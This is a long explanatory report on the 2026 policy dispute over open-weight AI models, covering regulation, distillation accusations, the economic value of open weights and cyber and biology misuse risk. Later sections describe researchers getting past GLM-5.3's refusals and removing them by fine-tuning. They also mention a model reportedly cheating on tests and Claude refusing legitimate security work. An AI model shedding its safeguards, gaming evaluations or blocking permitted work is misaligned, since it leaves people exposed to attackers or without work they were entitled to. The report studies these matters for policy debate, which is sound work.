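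Lehane reconciles these aims by saying that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. That is probably true, but the July dispute began with an open model that ranked near the top. Lehane also expects open models to get closer and closer to today's frontier, and he doesn't say what should happen when one reaches it. If the rules depend on capability, they would have to apply to that model, and OpenAI would then agree with Anthropic about which models to test. The two companies would still disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release.

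Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's choices in Massachusetts are consistent with this. Anthropic had endorsed a state bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

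### The charge of regulatory capture

Long before Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which occurs when companies get rules that serve their own interests at the public's expense. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the accusation in October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI czar. On July 19, 2026, Sacks extended the accusation to "the leading closed labs", which he called a duopoly that wanted the government to eliminate its open-source competitors.

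In August, David Sacks directly attacked the idea of a testing agency, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans apply for driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China accepted no such constraint (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

The mechanism is plausible because a test costs about the same whether a model earns billions or nothing, so it is a greater burden on a developer that gives its weights away. Delay also hurts a company trying to catch up. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. The rules it has favoured often exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training costs; the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is $500 million. In the copy of his post archived by The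 Code, he adds that Anthropic has advocated more rigorous tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

Exemptions of this kind address the objection made on behalf of start-ups and universities, but they do not help a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model, the sort of competitor that closed developers have most reason to fear. Such a company would face the same test as Anthropic, but could not rely on filters or account monitoring to pass it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

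There is some evidence that closed developers have sought more than testing. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios in July that leading labs or their allies brought it an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source did not name Anthropic, and Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated a ban. He acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but argues against it. The public record therefore fits poorly with the cruder version of Sacks's charge, that talk of safety is a cover for a ban. It is compatible with a milder version, that Anthropic may sincerely want tests that would still help large closed companies. Whether the tests did help them would depend on the threshold and the pass mark.

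Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, takes Amodei's side. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, even though big chains probably find it easier to comply. He notes that China already has stricter laws than America on labelling AI-generated content. This weakens the idea that China does not regulate AI, but Sacks was worried about delays to model releases, which a labelling law does not cause.

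### What each party stands to gain

Artzi sees self-interest on all sides and thinks it keeps the debate shallow. He discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, and he leaves Google out of his discussion. Forlini is similarly sceptical of the companies opposing a ban. The table draws mainly on Artzi's and Forlini's accounts.

| Party | Position in 2026 | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
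| Nvidia | Signed the letter; wants both open and closed models | Many buyers for its chips, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less |
| Hugging Face | Signed the letter | More models and users on its sharing platform |
| Replit, a coding service | Signed the letter; welcomes price pressure from Chinese models | Cheaper models that it can customise |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter; wants mandatory rules at the frontier | Less arbitrary government control over its releases, and protection for closed models that open ones undercut |
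| Anthropic | Did not sign; wants mandatory testing | Protection for its closed models, if testing slows open competitors |
| Academic researchers | Mostly favour open models | Models that they can study and modify |

These interests do not make anyone's argument wrong. Nobody can recall published weights, even if Anthropic profits from people worrying about it, and a hospital can keep its records in-house by running an open model, even if Nvidia sells it the chips. Anyone can check these claims without trusting the person who makes them.

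A party's interests matter more when a claim rests on its word, as when a company describes what it found in its own private records. Concessions are more credible because the party making them gains nothing from them, as when the signatories admit that modified models are hard to trace and Amodei admits that open weights strengthen competition.

Artzi's more useful complaint is that each side avoids questions that don't suit it. One is who will pay for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. The letter's signatories ask the government to help with computing power and shared training assets, but don't say how much a frontier model would need. Artzi also thinks state support is probably behind the rise of China's open models, though he admits that outsiders can only guess how much. If he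 is right, American developers of open models are competing with a subsidised product.

### How distillation became part of the dispute

Distillation and open weights are separate issues. A company can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed, or train an open model without distilling anyone else's. The two issues became linked because American companies accused the leading Chinese publishers of open weights of distilling American models.

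In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. By Anthropic's account, the companies got access through resellers, sent huge numbers of similar requests about skills such as coding and using software tools, and collected the answers as training material. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. OpenAI and Google published complaints within the same eleven days, according to *AI Distillation Explained* (Bouchard, 2026).

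In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The accusation gave the administration a way to act against Chinese developers without opposing open weights. Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation as part of open innovation but condemned covert, industrial distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for theft.

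The letter's signatories make nearly the same distinction, but they fear that a crackdown would affect ordinary practice. The fear has some basis because developers routinely distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten specialised "teacher" models. American products also depend on the accused companies' work. PBS reported that the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, had built its latest product on a Moonshot model.

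It isn't clear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think it could explain the model's performance, and his doubt carries some weight because OpenAI is among the companies complaining about distillation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also considers its effect overstated. Anthropic is highly confident about which laboratories ran the earlier campaigns, partly because account data matched the profiles of Moonshot staff, but most outsiders cannot check those records.

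Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if the developer publishes the weights. The point about safeguards adds little for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals anyway. Distillation matters more for timing, because if distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, stopping it would lengthen the capability lag.

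A test of Kimi K3's ability to break into a network would give the same result whether or not Moonshot copied Fable, and sanctions for copying would not remove the published weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says distillation mainly raises questions of contract law, and thinks breach of a company's terms of service is the strongest legal theory in most cases. Those terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. The firm also finds it hard to understand why an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

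By October Anthropic had added technical defences that it said cut how much reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Zhou reports that Sacks suggested such measures could reduce the need for government intervention. If the defences work, officials could deal with copying and dangerous capabilities separately.

### What the competing frames leave out

People on both sides often describe the dispute as open versus closed. This puts Kimi K3 in the same category as a small model that runs on a laptop, although only Kimi K3 is a candidate for frontier testing. It also leaves no clear place for OpenAI, which publishes an open model, sells closed ones and signed the letter. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer. This description leaves out capability, which is why Amodei and Lehane both prefer to talk about that.

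**Rivalry between America and China** has led to different recommendations. Just Security's article recommends testing Chinese models, publishing the results and using them to justify restrictions. It notes that when CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to assist with hacking and online fraud, the model never refused. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants America to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not cede the field. The industry letter has "American AI Leadership" in its title but never mentions China. A week before the letter appeared, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in which he presented China as a supporter of openness and urged countries not to define national security too broadly.

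Concern about propaganda or hidden flaws in Chinese models is a reason to treat them differently from American ones, but concern about attackers is not, because an American model with the same abilities would help an attacker just as much. The two governments are also not clearly on opposite sides. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its own open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in August that the Trump administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

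A single measure can both improve safety and protect companies from competition, but contrasting safety with protectionism draws attention to motives rather than effects. Amodei says that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American companies and do nothing to stop attackers. Mandatory testing might make the public safer and also shelter large companies. Judging it requires estimating the size of both effects, and knowing Amodei's motives would not help much with either.

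Sacks frames the dispute as diffusion against concentration. He says that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Publishing weights weakens a developer's control over its model, but the people who download it still need chips, which is why Amodei argues that open models solve only part of the problem. Lehane adds that frontier laboratories now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards would take some power away from them. Sacks's contrast also leaves out abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing a pandemic virus, which could be too powerful either for one company to control or for everyone to download.

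## What value do open weights create, and how well is it measured?

A testing rule limited to the strongest models would not apply to most open-weight models. How much it would reduce the benefits of open weights therefore depends on which benefits require the strongest models and which people could get just as well from a model some months behind. Economists have measured one benefit, lower prices, in some detail. The evidence for the others is mostly examples and argument.

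### Prices and competition

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model, and the sellers compete on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft selling GPT-5. From May to September 2025, they studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens (pieces of text about a word long). Open models cost $0.23, 87% less.

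In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, which suggests that open models aren't cheaper only because they are worse. Three comparisons from 2026 cover only the best open models and find smaller discounts: one by the venture investor Tunguz, one in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* and one in RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

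| Source | Comparison | Open model cheaper by |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, summer 2025 | Average prices on OpenRouter, weighted by use | 87% |
| Demirer and colleagues, December 2025 | Models with similar benchmark scores | About 90% |
| Tunguz, July 2026 | Median frontier-class open model against GPT-5.2 | About 15% |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open model against the leading closed one | 40% |
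| RedMonk, September 2026 | Kimi K3 against Claude Opus 4.8 | About half |
| RedMonk, September 2026 | Kimi K3 against Claude Fable 5 | About two-thirds |

Buyers seem to get the largest discounts on models slightly less capable than the best available. GLM-5.2, which came out a month before Kimi K3, cost $4.40 per million output tokens when Fable 5 cost $50, according to Hugging Face figures on the *Open source* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI. A rule that covered only the strongest models would probably not affect most of the cheapest ones.

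Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's 2025 data from OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue, even though open models were cheaper. To estimate how much buyers could have saved, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had an open rival with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on a test of postgraduate science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. When they simulated moving all use of these closed models to better, cheaper open ones, spending fell by about 70%. That would save $24.8 billion a year if the whole market, worth an estimated $35.1 billion, behaves like OpenRouter.

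This figure, which advocates of open models like, estimates savings that nobody has made. It leaves out any differences in quality that benchmarks miss and, as MIT Sloan notes in its summary of the work, the cost of switching. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue add that customers could get part of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

They also estimated that open models were already saving their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, compared with the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. This is the better starting point for estimating the cost of a restriction, though it is probably too low, because it assumes that closed developers would keep their prices the same after losing their cheapest competitors. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that they would not, and says he would pay ten times today's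 prices without hesitation.

It is hard to tell how much open models hold down the prices of closed ones. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and attributes some of the pressure on the leading companies to open-source development. But those companies also compete with one another. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and tend to release its better successor at about the same price. This looks like competition over quality, and open models may be only one cause of it.

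The 2025 figures are also going out of date. By Tunguz's count, open models handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in June 2026, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there in August were open. The open share varies widely over time and between studies. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose to 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December, while Nagle and Yue, using data from the same marketplace, never found it above about 30% that summer. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a private copy.

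### Control and freedom from a single supplier

A company that rents a closed model depends on the developer to keep offering it. In June 2026 Anthropic had to take its two most advanced models offline because of the US government's worries about China, as goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) reported that week. Nobody could have done that to weights already on a customer's machines. A customer who doesn't own enough machines can still move an open model from one hosting company to another, which helps when prices rise, as in August 2026, when DeepSeek more than doubled its output price.

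Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, says that open models give buyers a "credible right to exit" even if they do not beat the frontier. A buyer can bargain with a closed developer if the open alternative is good enough for its work. Nearly 200 start-ups signed a letter in July asking President Trump not to cut off the open models they build on, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. The letter shows that these start-ups depend on open models, but not how many of them needed the latest one.

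Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers in 2026. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Privacy is in principle a strength of open weights, but a company that runs its own model also has to secure its own servers. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its unfavorable findings about them deserve some extra weight.

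The customer's control is also limited because developers often do not disclose how they trained a model, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The customer can decide where the model runs and what it may connect to without knowing what it learned.

### Local languages and specialised work

Closed developers have little reason to build for small markets. The OECD finds that most models do not support many of the world's languages, and that models perform much worse in other languages than in English. Someone with the weights can add a language by fine-tuning, without persuading a large company that the work would be profitable.

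Mozilla's examples are a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, an app that lets East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. All three show what local control makes possible. None required an open frontier model, and the cassava model is small enough to fit on a phone.

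There are many adapted models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that 63% of new adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Upload counts are a poor measure of value because an abandoned student project counts as much as a tool that a hospital uses every day. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source has complete data on how people use open models, since anyone can run them anywhere. Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models from their estimates.

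The public data may also become less independent. Nvidia, which signed the July 2026 letter, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to reports cited by Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

### Research on the models themselves

Researchers who have a model's weights can change some of its internal numbers and see how its answers change, which a paid interface to a closed model does not usually allow. Open weights also make it easier to repeat another team's experiment, because the developer of a closed model can alter or retire the version that team used.

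Nobody has convincingly estimated the monetary value of open weights. Nagle and Yue exclude the knowledge that spreads from open models to other work, and say it could be worth more than everything they did measure. Artzi, who depends on open models, describes them as a lifeline for academic research. That account is credible, but it doesn't show how much research would stop if the newest models stayed closed.

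Most of this research would probably continue. Researchers can use last year's models to develop methods for finding hidden flaws, and university laboratories could seldom afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3 anyway. But to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, outsiders need either open weights or special access from a closed developer, and special access carries the risk to their independence that Bommasani and colleagues described.

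### Concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, led the 2023 paper arguing against immediately publishing some highly capable models. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), she told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. These views are compatible, since the paper also warned about corporate control.

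Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a company controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. He grants that many leaders of these companies are thoughtful, but says "good intentions are not a governance system". Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists under authoritarian governments need tools that nobody can switch off.

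An activist who needs a private translator or editor can use an older model. The broader argument, that open weights keep power from concentrating, depends much more on how close open models are to the frontier. If a few companies or governments have far more capable systems than everyone else, wide access to weaker ones does not remove their advantage. A lag of months could matter in a military contest or in AI research, where a better model can help build the next one.

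People still need chips to run an open model, and few companies supply them. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Training is even more concentrated, so the public gets an open frontier model only while a rich company or a state chooses to give one away.

If a model passes, testing would delay the spread of power only for as long as the test takes. If it fails, and the developer may still sell access to it but not publish its weights, the model's capabilities stay with the developer and its chosen customers. The argument that testing concentrates power is therefore strongest against rules that let companies keep using models considered too dangerous to publish.

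### The cost of testing only the strongest models

Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence that much of the value comes from models below the frontier. On a common index of ability, the most capable model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programmers used the most capable models, averaging 0.51, while the models used for translation averaged 0.32. The pattern partly reflects price, since a cheap frontier model might attract many people who now use weaker ones. Token counts also don't measure value, since one difficult programming task may be worth more than a large number of translated product reviews.

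Mozilla analysed tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. The analysis suggests that open models could handle tasks that take a person up to about eight hours and closed models up to about twelve, with open models catching up about four months later. On these figures, holding back the best open models would mainly affect people with tasks that take between eight and twelve hours, until a tested model arrived.

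Critics reply that a fixed capability cut-off goes out of date. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand, according to Demirer and colleagues. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would at first have covered one company's flagship and later models that hobbyists run at home. People's needs also change, as the median ability of the models used on OpenRouter rose by almost half during 2025. Legislators could raise the threshold over time, but whether they should depends on the level of capability at which models become dangerous.

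Delay reduces a model's value because models become outdated quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February. If open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, as Mozilla calculates, a four-week test would lengthen that gap by about a fifth. RedMonk found that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies often already take a hundred days or more, mostly for commercial reasons. Testing during that period would add little delay for many American developers, provided that the testers kept to a deadline.

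Small developers may suffer more from not knowing whether a testing rule applies to them. By December 2025 Demirer and colleagues had counted 75 organisations that made open models and 10 that made closed ones. Most of the 75 were far from the frontier, but a start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model would want to know whether it had to test its version again, and investors might not fund it while that was unclear. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers already struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that each alarming new closed model will bring pressure for burdensome rules on open ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such rules would favour closed systems. Both predictions are reasonable, but nobody has yet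 measured how much a testing rule deters investment.

Even a modest cost to open developers would matter if it left buyers with fewer suppliers. The OECD says countries that import AI risk higher prices, interruptions, export controls and suppliers that reserve their best models for favoured customers. Open weights protect against all of these, but the protection currently comes mostly from China. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August were Chinese. If Beijing restricted exports of new weights, as it is reportedly considering, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded but would need another source for better ones.

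## Do open weights add risk that closed models do not?

Most of the benefits of open weights come from models below the frontier, but the worry about misuse concerns the few most capable ones. In autumn 2026 people argued mainly about one of these, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced the model on August 14, the company warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. Z.ai then published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

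Competitors reacted before the weights were released. Greg Brockman of OpenAI posted a warning on August 17 about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, though in July he had called having more models "a good thing", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### How well GLM-5.3 attacks computers

CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber abilities on September 17, and Anthropic published a study on September 29. Both used ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to write an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the test's five scoring tiers, the highest of which is running any command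 on the target machine.

Anthropic's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had limited to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is well within what chance would produce, so the two models were about equal on this test. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results of both the Anthropic and the CAISI tests.

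An attacker with a 12% success rate can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 73% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. Anthropic reported earlier that Mythos Preview, under somewhat different conditions, had fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws at least once.

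CAISI scored the same test differently, taking the best of three attempts at each task and giving partial credit. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% by this method, and the best American model scored 100%. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 more broadly, on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Z.ai had also published its own scores, which Baptista and Chen reported.

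| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three, partial credit | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing | 9.4% | Best American model: 44.4% |
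| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed | No earlier open-weight model did as well |

All four testers have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3, and it ends its study by asking governments to test the model's successors. CAISI is part of an administration that wants the world to build on American models and has accused Chinese developers of copying them. Z.ai attracts customers with high scores, and Irregular's business depends on people taking AI security seriously.

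Their results nevertheless agree on the main points. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic's finding sounds more alarming but also implies a lag of about four months, since GLM-5.3 came out in August and did slightly worse than a model announced in April. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, estimates a longer lag. Z.ai's own figures also show its model well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no model to sell, concluded on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) from the news site 日本時事新聞.

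Anthropic also claims that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold, because GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on Anthropic's test with open-source programs. That result is weak evidence by itself, since the gap between GLM-5.3's 4% and zero on 100 tasks could be partly luck, but it is more convincing alongside the other tests. In July, CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3, until then the strongest open model they had tested for this, scored 32% on ExploitBench. If CAISI scored GLM-5.3 the same way, the best open-weight score nearly doubled in under two months.

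Memorized code may inflate some of these scores. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easy to spot, but it would help an attacker much less in finding an unknown flaw. Irregular also saw closed models draw on remembered code, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

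GLM-5.3 can also find flaws that it could not have remembered. One of Anthropic's researchers had it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, wrote a working attack for a Chrome bug that was already public. It took eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These were single sessions run by experts who knew where to point the model, so they show that such attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often a less skilled person would succeed.

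It is also unclear how much damage a model at the level of Mythos Preview can do. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The research group Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found them too, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and the defenders searched much harder than before. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the ability to find vulnerabilities but not the funding for a search of that size.

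### How far its safeguards hold

GLM-5.3 is trained to refuse harmful requests, and it initially declined more than 90% of clearly harmful ones in Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues then tried three techniques for getting past the refusals, running each variant 50 times in a simulated setting. GLM-5.3 complied 64%, 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The researchers report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

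The comparison is uneven. Vonk points out that Anthropic could try only the first technique on Claude, because the other two need access that Anthropic does not give its customers. The 64% figure therefore reflects how well Z.ai trained its model to refuse, and a more careful developer might have lowered it. The two higher figures have more to do with publishing the weights, and would probably be high for any open-weight model that relied on trained refusals.

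Anthropic's team also made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests and answered science questions as well as before. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Most people who want such a version don't need to spend that money, because others posted modified copies online within days of the release.

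The safety non-profit SaferAI had evaluated the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, so the comparison of the two models' hacking ability is incomplete.

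Irregular likewise found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 attack scenarios, which seems to conflict with the 90% refusal rate. Both results could hold if the model declines openly malicious requests but accepts benchmark exercises as legitimate work. Much of this work is legitimate, since security staff test their own networks in this way, and Claude-like caution kept Hugging Face from using closed models to analyse the July 2026 break-in. A refusal rate of zero is therefore poor evidence about a model's value to defenders, but it does mean that the model would not have refused someone with bad intentions on those tasks.

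Hardware is still a practical barrier to misuse. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on a laptop, so a criminal who wants a private copy has to rent data-centre machines, but does not have to tell their owner what they will be used for.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In June, security researchers worried that GLM-5.2 would make automated hacking much cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But Nathan Lambert's October essay "The cyber risk discourse is broken" found little public sign of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release.

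How much this lack of public reports proves depends on how likely the public is to hear about such an attack and learn which model the attacker used. The victim of a break-in may find a stolen password or a malicious program, but neither shows whether a model wrote the attack, let alone which one. The developer of a closed model has a record of the attacker's requests, but Z.ai has none when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is a large part of the model's appeal to criminals, who could use it for every stage of an attack without a company watching.

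The lack of publicly reported attacks using GLM-5.3 is good evidence against a large number of serious attacks, but poor evidence against a handful. Suppose that each serious attack has a 10% chance of being publicly tied to the model within the first weeks. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 35% if there had been ten attacks (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and about 0.003% if there had been a hundred. Nobody knows the true detection rate, and attacks by one group are likely to come to light together, but the conclusion holds for any plausible rate above a few percent.

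The period is also short, given that companies often discover intrusions months after they happen and criminals need time to adopt new tools. Statistics that don't depend on identifying the model, such as the number of ransom payments or newly exploited flaws, would show a large increase in attacks sooner, although closed models or better-organised gangs could cause the same increase.

Misuse of open weights is easier to detect when people share the output. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, reported that offenders were making such images offline with openly published image generators. Investigators could find the images even though they could not watch anyone make them. This is the best-documented serious harm from open weights, but the models involved are tiny by current standards, and a test for dangerous capabilities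 in cyberattack or biology would not have flagged them.

Lambert's observation should therefore lower estimates of the immediate danger, especially the danger that publishing a model of this kind would quickly lead to widespread, visible damage. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, which attackers try to hide.

### Biological weapons

A lack of reported misuse is even weaker evidence of safety for biological weapons, because very few people have ever tried to make one and a single success could be catastrophic. The evidence comes instead from experiments that measure how much a model helps a novice. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models with additional protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

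*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most realistic of these experiments. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use leading AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few finishers, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on who finished.

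The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI could therefore have hindered participants or helped them substantially.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks that can be done at a computer, such as answering difficult questions about laboratory methods. Novices who used AI models were about four times as accurate as those who did not, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About nine in ten said they had little trouble getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

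The two findings are compatible. A model can provide knowledge much more easily than it can provide manual skill, suitable equipment or the habit of noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. For now, the laboratory trial gives the better estimate of the danger, because a weapon has to be physically made. But its participants used models from mid-2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably better than the ones in the trial. Neither study tested GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

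Open models appear to be close behind closed models in biology knowledge, but to refuse fewer sensitive requests. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models and found that it refused none of the biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons. CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

The biological case for treating open weights differently therefore rests more on how much harm is possible than on proof that today's models can cause it. A developer that waited for proof might get it only from an attack. But anyone who wants to restrict a particular model still has to explain why it would help an attacker more than the models in the laboratory trial, which made no clear difference to which participants finished.

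### Models that break instructions

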